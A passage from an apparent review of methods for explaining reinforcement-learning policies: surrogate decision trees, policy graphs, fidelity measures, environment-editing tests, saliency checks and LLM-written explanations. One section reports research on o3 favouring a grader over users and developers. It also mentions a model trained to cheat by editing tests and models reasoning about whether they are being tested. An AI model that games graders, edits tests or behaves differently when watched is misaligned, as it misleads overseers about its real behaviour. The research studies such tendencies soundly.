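In the bicycle study, any different action counted, even moving seven bikes instead of six, which few people would ask to have explained. Gajcin and Dusparic make the same point about driving: a passenger is unlikely to ask why the steering angle changed slightly but may well ask why the car took one route over another. They propose counterfactuals for plans and whole policies as well as single actions. They also add the agent's goal, its priorities among several objectives, outside events and social expectations to the list of what may change. For example, the explanation for a taxi's detour might be that it was on its way to collect a second passenger and would otherwise have gone straight to the destination.

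That explanation is sound if the policy takes its current goal as an input, because an analyst can then change the goal and rerun the policy. Most policies trained for one task have no such input, so "had it pursued another goal" doesn't correspond to anything an analyst can change.

To find a counterfactual for a course of action, the analyst has to run the policy from the altered state and compare the resulting course with the original. This can give different results from comparing single actions. A taxi that drives east and then south, instead of south and then east, has changed its first action but arrives at the same place at the same time. Two states may also lead to the same first action but different routes ten steps later, a difference STACHE would miss.

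### Fitting a surrogate

A decision tree fitted only to logged states and actions often works badly once it has to act for itself. A small error takes it into a state that the policy never visits, where the tree has no examples to follow, and it makes a worse error there. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by collecting more data where the surrogate goes. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger, works as follows:

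1. Run the policy and record its action in each state.
2. Fit a tree to the records, drawing important states more often.
3. Let the tree act in the environment, and ask the policy what it would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the answers to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 2 is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the loss from taking the worst action there. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this equals the HIGHLIGHTS importance score. VIPER therefore needs Q-values and a running environment as well as queries. For policies without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the action probabilities, which measures the policy's preference among actions more than the importance of the state.

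In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. The tree's input was seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, not the screen itself, so it could not have revealed whether the network relied on other parts of the picture, such as the on-screen score. A tree with one question and two answers was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart.

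Decision trees have limits as stand-ins for a policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the policy well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Size matters because people can't take in all the rules of a large tree. A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 endpoints, each with its own rule, though a person can still follow a single path or have a language model put it into words. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* shows that a tree which groups states by action can scatter each group across the map. In a grid of four rooms, VIPER grouped the states into "up", "down", "left" and "right". Grouping states by where the policy tends to go next roughly recovered the rooms, with the doorways as intermediate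 goals.

### Graphs and linear pieces

An abstract policy graph also shows where the policy leads next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds one from logged transitions and the policy's value function, without collecting new data. The method first groups the states by action, then keeps splitting groups on the yes/no feature that makes the largest difference to the value, until no feature makes much difference within any group. Each group becomes a node, and each arrow shows the share of logged transitions from one node that led to another. A reader can use the graph to predict a sequence of actions.

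They tested it on simulated production tasks in which making one item may require others. In a task with 15 possible items, the graphs correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time when built with transitions from 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with transitions from 80%. The graphs stayed small as the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion. When actions had random effects, predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went. One weakness is that the splits depend on value, and a feature can change the expected return without changing the policy's actions.

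A decision tree that gives one fixed action per leaf is poorly suited to policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, instead assign each state to the cell with the nearest centre and fit a linear formula in each cell. The method adds cells where the original agent's critic, the network that estimates its Q-values, gives the surrogate's actions the lowest values. This can pick out states that are bad whatever the agent does, a problem that VIPER avoids by using a difference between Q-values. The method also uses a fixed set of 100 episodes and does not collect more data from the states the surrogate reaches.

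Small surrogates of this kind are easy to read. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one cell near the start had the formula

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the position and v the velocity. For a stationary car at x = −0.5, the force is −0.64, so the car backs up the opposite slope. When it returns through the same point at v = 0.04, the force is 0.95, and it accelerates towards the goal.

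The table compares the surrogates' own rewards with those of the original policies.

| Surrogate | Task | Policy's reward | Surrogate's reward | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (Bastani and colleagues) | Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 nodes |
| Tree (Bastani and colleagues) | Simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Linear pieces (Deproost and colleagues) | Hill-climbing car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 pieces |
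| Linear pieces (Deproost and colleagues) | Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 pieces |
| Linear pieces (Deproost and colleagues) | Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 pieces |

When Deproost and colleagues placed the cells at random, the surrogates did about as well on the first two of their tasks in the table but needed more than twice as many pieces. On the walker, the random version scored only 195.1 with 364 pieces, so more pieces do not guarantee a better imitation.

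### Reward and fidelity

A surrogate can earn as much reward as the policy while acting differently, or fail while acting almost identically. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a T-step example in which one imitator disagrees with the policy in a single step and earns nothing, while another disagrees in every step but one and earns almost the full reward. A high reward shows that the surrogate is good at the task, but fidelity to the policy matters more for an explanation, and average fidelity can obscure where the two differ.

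In an invented example, a decision tree agrees with a driving policy on 970 of 1,000 logged states. Of the 30 disagreements, 20 occur in the 40 states near a hazard.

| States | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the hazard | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 960 | 950 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

If the only actions are braking and coasting, the tree does no better near the hazard than random guessing. The overall 97% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a tree that always predicts coasting would score the same if the policy coasts in 970 of the 1,000 states.

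Weighting the states by how much the action matters brings the problem into the average. If a wrong action costs 10 near the hazard and 0.1 elsewhere, the weighted fidelity is

(20 × 10 + 950 × 0.1) / (40 × 10 + 960 × 0.1) = 295 / 496 ≈ 59%

The choice of states matters just as much. Suppose the tree spends 200 of every 1,000 steps near the hazard when it drives. If its agreement rates near the hazard and elsewhere stay the same, its fidelity on its own journeys would be about 89%. A report should therefore say whose journeys supplied the states and give a separate figure for each kind of situation that matters. The 50% rate near the hazard is also uncertain. With 40 independent states, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 35% and 65%, and the range is probably wider if the states are consecutive moments of one drive, because those are not independent.

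Even perfect fidelity would not show that the tree uses the same inputs as the policy. A tree fitted to the lamp policy's log could split on the obstacle instead of the lamp, and would then be wrong in both conflict states. Collecting more data by letting the tree drive does not help, because the lamp and the obstacle still coincide in every state it reaches.

Surrogates can also have faults that the policy lacks. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues wanted to replace the network with a tree they could verify, so they repaired the tree and proved that it never loses. The proof covers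 only the tree, so it gives no guarantee about the network to someone who keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it.

Counterfactuals offer a quick way to test a surrogate. For the Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues could compute in under three seconds per state how much the state could change without changing the tree's action. The same calculation finds the nearest state where the action does change, and the analyst can query the policy there to see whether its action changes too. For example, a hypothetical driving tree that brakes for obstacles closer than 12 metres and otherwise coasts predicts that the policy will coast at 13. If the policy brakes at 13 metres, the tree's threshold is wrong, and the analyst can add that state to the records and fit the tree again.

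## Testing what the policy relies on

A saliency map, a counterfactual or a surrogate can suggest that a policy relies on a feature, but testing this requires changing the feature in the environment and watching what the policy does. Most published claims about agents are made without this test, and only three of the 46 that Atrey and colleagues collected came with further experiments. For one of these, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, ran it several more times and found that it died mainly of suffocation. The other two claims were by Annasamy and Sycara, who added the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear the ships.

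### From a claim to an experiment

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form: certain features are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, for instance, people often say that agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and then aim the ball at it. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that spot. A test of such a claim has five steps:

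1. Write down a result that would refute the claim. If the agent aims at tunnels, moving the tunnel to the left should send more balls to the left.
2. Change the state of the environment and let the environment draw the new observation, rather than painting over pixels.
3. Record the predicted result before running the policy.
4. Measure behaviour, such as actions or reward, as well as saliency.
5. Make a control change of similar size to something that should not matter if the claim is true.

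The second step can still go wrong if the edit changes too much. Mirroring the wall in Breakout alters the game but preserves the tunnel, so it is a fair test of a claim about tunnels. Teleporting the player unintentionally alters other things that matter, such as the distance to every enemy. Causal modellers call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

A policy may do badly after an edit simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. To control for this, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above it in Breakout, as well as the bricks. Claims that name a change and a predicted result also suit automated checking.

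### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can edit any part of the game state. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar and made saliency maps using three methods: gradients, blurring and object removal.

The saliency of a tunnel in Breakout depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. In the researchers' original frame, the tunnel was highly salient. If this was because the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should have followed the tunnel wherever it went. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so the agent might have been responding only to tunnels near its paddle. But the original pattern did not return when the researchers moved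 the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks.

This result undermines the map as evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at tunnels, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the ball went. Testing whether the agent aims at tunnels would require playing on from the edited frames and counting how often the ball enters the tunnel.

The second test did measure behaviour. Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers edited the displayed score in four ways:

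| Edit | What the display showed |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | A return to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | A new number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | One number between 0 and 200 for the whole game |
| Decreasing | 3,000 at the start, falling by 1 to 20 at every step |

They ran 50 games for each edit and looked at the first 1,000 steps. All four edits reduced the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display changed over time almost as it did in the unedited game. When saliency was measured by removing objects, its change correlated only weakly with the change in reward. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so even at the highest, one accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. The paper's text describes only one of the four correlations as statistically significant, while its appendix gives p-values below 0.001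 for three. Consecutive steps of a game are not independent, so the true p-values would be larger.

The fall in reward is evidence that the agent relies on the displayed score. The saliency maps had highlighted the right part of the screen but gave little indication of which edits would reduce the reward most. The experiment does not show how the agent uses the score. The agent may have memorised a route, or unusual digits may disrupt its processing of the whole screen. Editing another part of the screen for comparison would have helped distinguish these explanations.

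The third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player. In 1,000 frames of play, saliency measured by object removal showed no consistent relation to distance from the player. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

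With the blur method, all five enemies were more salient in ordinary play when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one showed a statistically significant effect, and it was weak (−0.13). The pattern mostly disappeared in the experiment, although the researchers had fewer test positions for the other four enemies and could have missed a small effect. As with the tunnel, the experiment tested only saliency. Testing whether the agent avoids enemies would require putting one in its path and seeing whether it turns back.

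Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Beylier and colleagues largely accept this criticism and use the maps more strictly, comparing saliency profiles between groups of agents and pairing the profiles with tests of behaviour. In Breakout, the agents whose saliency was concentrated on the bricks were the ones that failed when the bricks changed colour. This match between saliency and behaviour is much better evidence of what a policy relies on than a single heatmap.

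In a game with five objects, it is reasonable to recolour each object in turn without computing saliency. With hundreds of features, or features that nobody has thought to list, saliency helps to decide what to edit first. In the Amidar experiment, for example, few people would have thought of editing the score if the saliency maps had not highlighted it.

### Two conflict states

The invented car's log could not distinguish between the obstacle policy, the lamp policy and the policy that brakes for either, but two edits to the simulator can. One puts an obstacle ahead with the lamp off, and the other clears the road and lights the lamp.

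| Obstacle, lamp off | Clear road, lamp on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Coasts | Obstacle policy |
| Coasts | Brakes | Lamp policy |
| Brakes | Brakes | Either policy |
| Coasts | Coasts | None of the three; perhaps the car needs both signals |

The bottom row is useful because it could show that the analyst's list of candidates was incomplete.

If the policy's owner returns probabilities, two queries are enough. If the analyst sees only sampled actions, they can run each state five times and take the majority action. When the policy brakes or coasts with probability 0.9, that action is the majority 99.1% of the time. With ten runs, the analyst therefore identifies the right policy about 98% of the time.

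As a control, the analyst could light a different lamp on the dashboard. If the car brakes for that too, it may be responding to any bright spot near the wheel. The test only distinguishes between features that the analyst separated. An obstacle in a simulator usually casts a shadow, so a policy that brakes for shadows would look like one that brakes for obstacles. Each additional feature makes the test longer. If k yes/no features always agree in the log, there are 2ᵏ − 2 states in which they conflict, which is 2 for two features, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten.

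### When nobody can edit the state

Suppose the car runs only on real roads and its lamp is wired to the obstacle sensor, so the analyst has to wait for the lamp to fail. If the bulb is broken in one of every 10,000 steps with an obstacle, a log with 300,000 such steps contains about 30 natural conflict states. The obstacle policy would brake in about 27 of them and the lamp policy in about 3, so the log could rule out one of the two. But a broken bulb never produces a lit lamp on a clear road, so the log cannot distinguish the obstacle policy from the either policy. An accurate report would say that the car brakes for obstacles without the lamp, and that it is unknown whether it would brake for the lamp alone.

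If two features can never vary separately, policies that rely on one or the other will behave identically, and the difference has no practical consequences. The difference matters when something changes one feature without the other, such as a redesigned dashboard. Editing camera images can partly test which feature a policy relies on. Atrey and colleagues note that one could produce their shifted Breakout walls by editing pixels, though with more effort. The test is valid only if the edited image matches what the camera would have recorded had the scene really changed.

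Editing frames is also a problem for policies with a memory, because if the lamp vanishes halfway through a drive, the edited frame contradicts the earlier ones. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits do not work well on such agents. Disconnecting the lamp before the drive starts is cleaner.

### Checking a saliency method with random weights

Editing the environment tests a claim about a policy, while other tests check whether a saliency method responds to the policy at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced the best-known of these, which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Huber and colleagues later used it on Atari agents. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so changing the weights must change the gradient map. If a method's map stays the same after all the learned weights have been randomised,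 the map cannot be informative about what the network learned.

In this test, the experimenter randomises the layers either cumulatively, until none of the original weights are left, or one at a time, leaving the rest intact. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a companion test, which compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. The review reports that two methods for images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. The shuffled-label test does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which has no labels to shuffle.

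Failing the test does not necessarily discredit a method, because the result depends on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld showed this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They made images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's maps. When an image contains only one object, a map that highlights it can look right for almost any network.

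Passing is also weak evidence, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and printed the output as a map would pass. An outsider cannot randomise the weights, but the owner could provide query access to an untrained copy of the policy, and the outsider could check whether its maps differ from the trained policy's.

### Why some scores cannot settle the question

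Some saliency scores cannot reliably show how a model responds to a feature, however carefully someone computes them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties. One is completeness. The scores φ of all the features must add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

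Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The other property, linearity, means here that if the model's output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature, then each feature's score must depend only on its own term. SHAP, a widely used way of computing Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

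In an invented example, a policy's probability of braking, f, depends only on speed. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and the baseline is a stationary car. Because speed is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be f(50) − f(0).

| Policy | 45 km/h | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 0 km/h (baseline) | Score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
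| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat, with a different baseline output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Speed has a score of zero in the top three policies, even though each responds differently to a small increase in speed. In the last policy, speed has a score of 0.3, even though small changes in speed have no effect. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether driving slightly faster would make braking more likely.

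The general proof works the same way. It keeps any chosen behaviour near the current input fixed, then uses a straight line outside that region and adjusts its slope until the average output over the baseline gives the desired score. The argument extends to many features by linearity, because each feature can have its own term.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the region of interest. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include the local behaviours in question, joined to linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

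Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a reader who uses the score to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that one is true. Taking the worst case for each over all possible models,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

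Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

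The theorem covers the version of SHAP that draws missing features independently. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that uses matching states but have not proved it. The theorem does not cover blurring or SARFA, whose scores are not complete, though those methods have no guarantee of their own. It also does not apply to features with only two values, such as the obstacle and lamp in the invented car example. The same problem can still occur with such features, since the policy that brakes for either signal and the one that brakes only for both had identical Shapley values.

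Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model enough times to find out. For a single feature, suppose δ is the width of the range to check, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is the steepest the output can be. With n queries at random points in the range, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

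The limit on steepness means an effect cannot appear and vanish within a tiny interval, so random queries will eventually find it. For the car, take a range δ of 10 km/h, a braking probability that changes by at most L = 0.1 per km/h, and an effect ε of 0.05. Then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, and 22 queries detect the effect with a probability of about 90%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. The researchers needed about 20,000 in an example with ten features.

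### Problems with deletion tests

Researchers often rank saliency methods with a deletion test, in which they remove the most salient parts of an input first and measure how quickly the model's output falls. This is the reverse of the insertion metric that Huber and colleagues used. The Atari comparison showed that insertion scores depend on what covers the screen. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar problem in a network that classifies breast MRI scans.

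The table gives the area under the curve of the network's confidence as the researchers remove patches of the scan, and lower is better. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both combine gradients with the network's activations. For the last column, the researchers blocked each patch from the network's attention calculation instead of painting over it, so the patch had no effect on the result.

| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Blocked patches |
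|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beats a random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random, but with blocked patches both are clearly better. Poolpol and colleagues think black patches produce images so unlike real scans that the network's confidence falls whichever patches are removed first. Their network was only 57% accurate across three classes, so the exact ranking may not carry over to more accurate networks.

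Blocking patches requires a particular type of network and access to its internals, so someone who can only query the policy has to replace pixels instead. They can still compare each method with a random order and distrust any test in which every method scores about the same as random.

The methods being compared also have to explain the same output. Grad-CAM normally makes a map for one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, its score with blocked patches worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random. A map of what affects any of a policy's actions would be at a similar disadvantage in a test that tracks only the chosen action.

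A correct map can seem to fail at the first step if either of two inputs is enough to trigger the same action, as with the car that brakes for either signal.

### A console with known wiring

All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system for which the right answers are available. They rewrote the Atari 2600 console as two programs that compute gradients through the whole machine, from its processor and memory to the picture. On all 64 tested games, both programs matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

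The idea comes from a 2017 experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502 processor. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised. The researchers could tell because engineers already knew how the processor worked.

A digital machine normally has no useful gradients, because its memory addresses and yes/no decisions change in discrete steps. Maier and colleagues run the exact machine forwards, so the game plays correctly, and use smooth approximations of these steps to calculate approximate gradients backwards. For example, they treat a program's decision to jump to another instruction as a gradual switch.

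They demonstrated this with the joystick in Space Invaders, which moves the player's cannon left and right. An ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is converted to a whole-number column index. Anyone trusting that gradient would have concluded that the joystick had no effect on the picture. When they used a smooth approximation of the position, the gradient for "right" was nonzero only at the cannon. The reverse calculation, which estimates how each joystick direction affects a move to the right, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

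Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated this on one control in one game. They have not ranked any saliency methods on the console or studied a trained agent. The known wiring shows how the joystick moves the cannon, but not why a policy pushed the joystick. To test a method against a known answer about a policy, researchers have to build that answer in, for instance by training a policy to use a particular cue and then checking whether the method finds it.

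### Setting a grader against users and developers

Højmark and colleagues used planted answers of this kind to check their experiment on OpenAI's o3. They trained copies of the model on invented documents in which the grader and another party want different things, much as the obstacle and the lamp conflict in a conflict state. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, because the copies might imitate that behavior.

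An earlier version that changed beliefs about only one party failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The edit had therefore also changed the model's belief about what the leadership wanted. Describing two parties with opposite wishes and then swapping those wishes in a second copy removes this ambiguity.

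Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the rate at which a model uses a style, the measure is

logit R(grader wants it, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants it, grader does not)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). The logit scale prevents differences from shrinking when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking between the two copies was 4.2 for the late version of o3 and 0.7 for the early one.

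The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which made six pairs. With three style choices and two directions for each pair, the researchers trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader grew during o3's training in all three pairs that included it. The other pairs changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those pairs should have shifted too.

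To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. That copy had moved towards users compared with the original model, but anyone looking only at its final scores would have misidentified its aim.

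A further check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

All of this required further training. Someone who can only query the model has to state the conflicting wishes in the prompt, which Højmark and colleagues also tried. Both the early and the late version of o3 shifted towards the grader, so queries alone were enough to detect the tendency, but they did not show it growing during training. When the conflict appeared in the system or developer message, the early version shifted more than the late one. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line to the prompt changed the shifts from +19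 and +40 percentage points to −9 and −5.

The researchers' main explanation is that later models reason more about whether they are being tested. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this, including a passage from GPT-5.5 about whether the stated preference was a trap. But the researchers judged the prompted test partly by whether it gave the ranking they expected. They also acknowledge that its results would fit a late version that was no more inclined to follow the grader.

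The training-based test also has a weakness, because researchers use measurements of a modified copy to draw conclusions about the original model. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after the extra training, so they cannot rule out that the documents changed more than the intended beliefs.

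## Turning the signals into written explanations

Few users can work with a table of saliency scores or a surrogate with hundreds of nodes, so researchers now often use a large language model to turn such signals into plain English. Software first converts the signals into text. The language model then receives this text in a prompt, along with a description of the task and the user's question, and writes an answer. Because the language model is separate from the policy, it can rely only on the prompt and its general knowledge.

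A written explanation can be wrong because the signal is wrong, because the language model misinterprets a correct signal, or because the model fills a gap with information about the task that didn't come from the signal. The invented examples below concern the car with the lamp policy.

| Source of the error | What the language model writes | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal: the lamp scores 0 because the software that removed it painted a lit lamp in its place | The lamp had no effect | Recompute the score with a different replacement |
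| Misreading: the lamp scores 0.8, the fall in the probability of braking when it is removed | There is an 80% chance that the lamp caused the braking | Compare the sentence with the definition of the score |
| Prior knowledge: the record lists only the action and what was in view | The car braked to avoid hitting the obstacle | Look for an entry that supports the sentence |

The last error is the hardest to notice, because the sentence describes what a sensible driver would do.

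### Misreading a correct record

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez et al., 2025) measured how often language models misread attribution scores. Seven models explained an agent's action from the state, the action and an Integrated Gradients score for each input. The agents either balanced a pole on a cart or landed a simulated spacecraft. People then rated each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness (whether it got the physics and the agent's goal right) and for fidelity (whether it used the inputs with the highest scores).

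On the spacecraft task, the two models trained to reason at length before answering were o1-preview, which averaged 2.00 on both measures, and DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 1.93. Reasoning models therefore rarely misread records by early 2025, at least when the records had only eight inputs. GPT-4o averaged about 1, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.48. Fine-tuning Llama on 500 checked examples per task raised its soundness to 1.90.

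"Fidelity" here means agreement with the attribution scores, not with the policy. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably show how a model responds to a feature. An explanation with a perfect fidelity rating could therefore describe the scores accurately but still mislead readers about the policy.

### A decision path in the prompt

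One way to limit a language model's guessing is to give it a short list of rules to explain. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, first fit a decision tree to the policy. For each decision to be explained, they trace its path through the tree from root to leaf and put that path into the prompt, along with a description of the task and a few example explanations.

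Their main test used a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanation of every action. "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, "search" agents explored every room first, and "fixed" agents followed a set route and ignored everything else.

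The most informative cases were ambiguous states, where a rescue agent and a search agent would take the same action now but different actions next. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy. The first two rows cover only ambiguous states, and each figure in them is based on 20 explanations.

| Agent's strategy | With the decision path | With sample states and actions | With no information about behaviour |
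|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without information about the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 treated rescuing people as the agent's goal, so it did well when that was true. Giving it samples of the agent's past actions did not correct this assumption, but giving it the decision path did. A search agent's decision path contains only checks for whether rooms have been explored, even when rubble is in view, which is hard to reconcile with a rescue goal.

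GPT-4 sometimes predicted an agent's actions correctly without understanding the agent. Given sample states and actions, it predicted the fixed agent's next move 65% of the time because it had noticed that the agent moved north and south, but it never gave the right reason. Given the decision path when a rescue agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 explained the current action perfectly but predicted the next one only 40% of the time, since the path contained only the rules behind the current action.

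Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. People predicted more accurately with explanations based on decision paths than with no explanation, explanations based on sample states, or the path itself written out from a template. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy with a human expert's explanations, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the comparison depended on only 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not.

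Participants showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over those based on sample states, even though the latter led to worse predictions. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could be true of some other agent. Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks had no significant relation to which explanations contained invented facts, although the estimate was imprecise. Relying on readers to catch such errors would be unwise.

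The path does not correct errors in the tree. If a tree fitted to the lamp policy's log splits on the obstacle, the prompt will contain a rule about obstacles, and even a careful language model will explain that rule. The method also needs named inputs rather than raw images. Hand-written strategies are probably easier for a tree to imitate than trained networks are, so the results may be better than they would be for most deployed policies.

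### Summaries of a whole policy

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, ask the language model to summarise an agent's strategy from many complete episodes. Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into text, for example that the agent faces a locked door, has a key to its left and moves forward. For small grid games, the prompt contains 50 episodes. In the survival game Crafter, the text is too long for one prompt. The published version of the method, *From Actions to Words*, handles such cases by splitting the text into parts, summarising each part and then summarising the summaries.

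The same prompt can produce different summaries, so the researchers generate ten and choose one automatically. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists, ranks the summaries by distance from the average and takes the fifth closest. The closest summaries tend to be generic, and the most distant ones contain details that apply only to particular situations.

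To check the accuracy of the generated summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with reinforcement learning experience to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate points, counting a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. On average, the generated summaries covered 84% of the students' points (recall), and the students endorsed 84% of the generated points (precision). The students unanimously rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent squares.

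These scores measure whether a summary matches what an informed viewer sees, which is less demanding than showing what the policy relies on. One summary called an agent in Crafter "predictable" and said that it failed to learn from its failures, but the agent chose every action at random, so nothing it did could reflect a strategy or a failure to adapt. This summary still had the highest precision of the eight that the students assessed, at 0.93. It described the results fairly, since the agent did badly in every episode.

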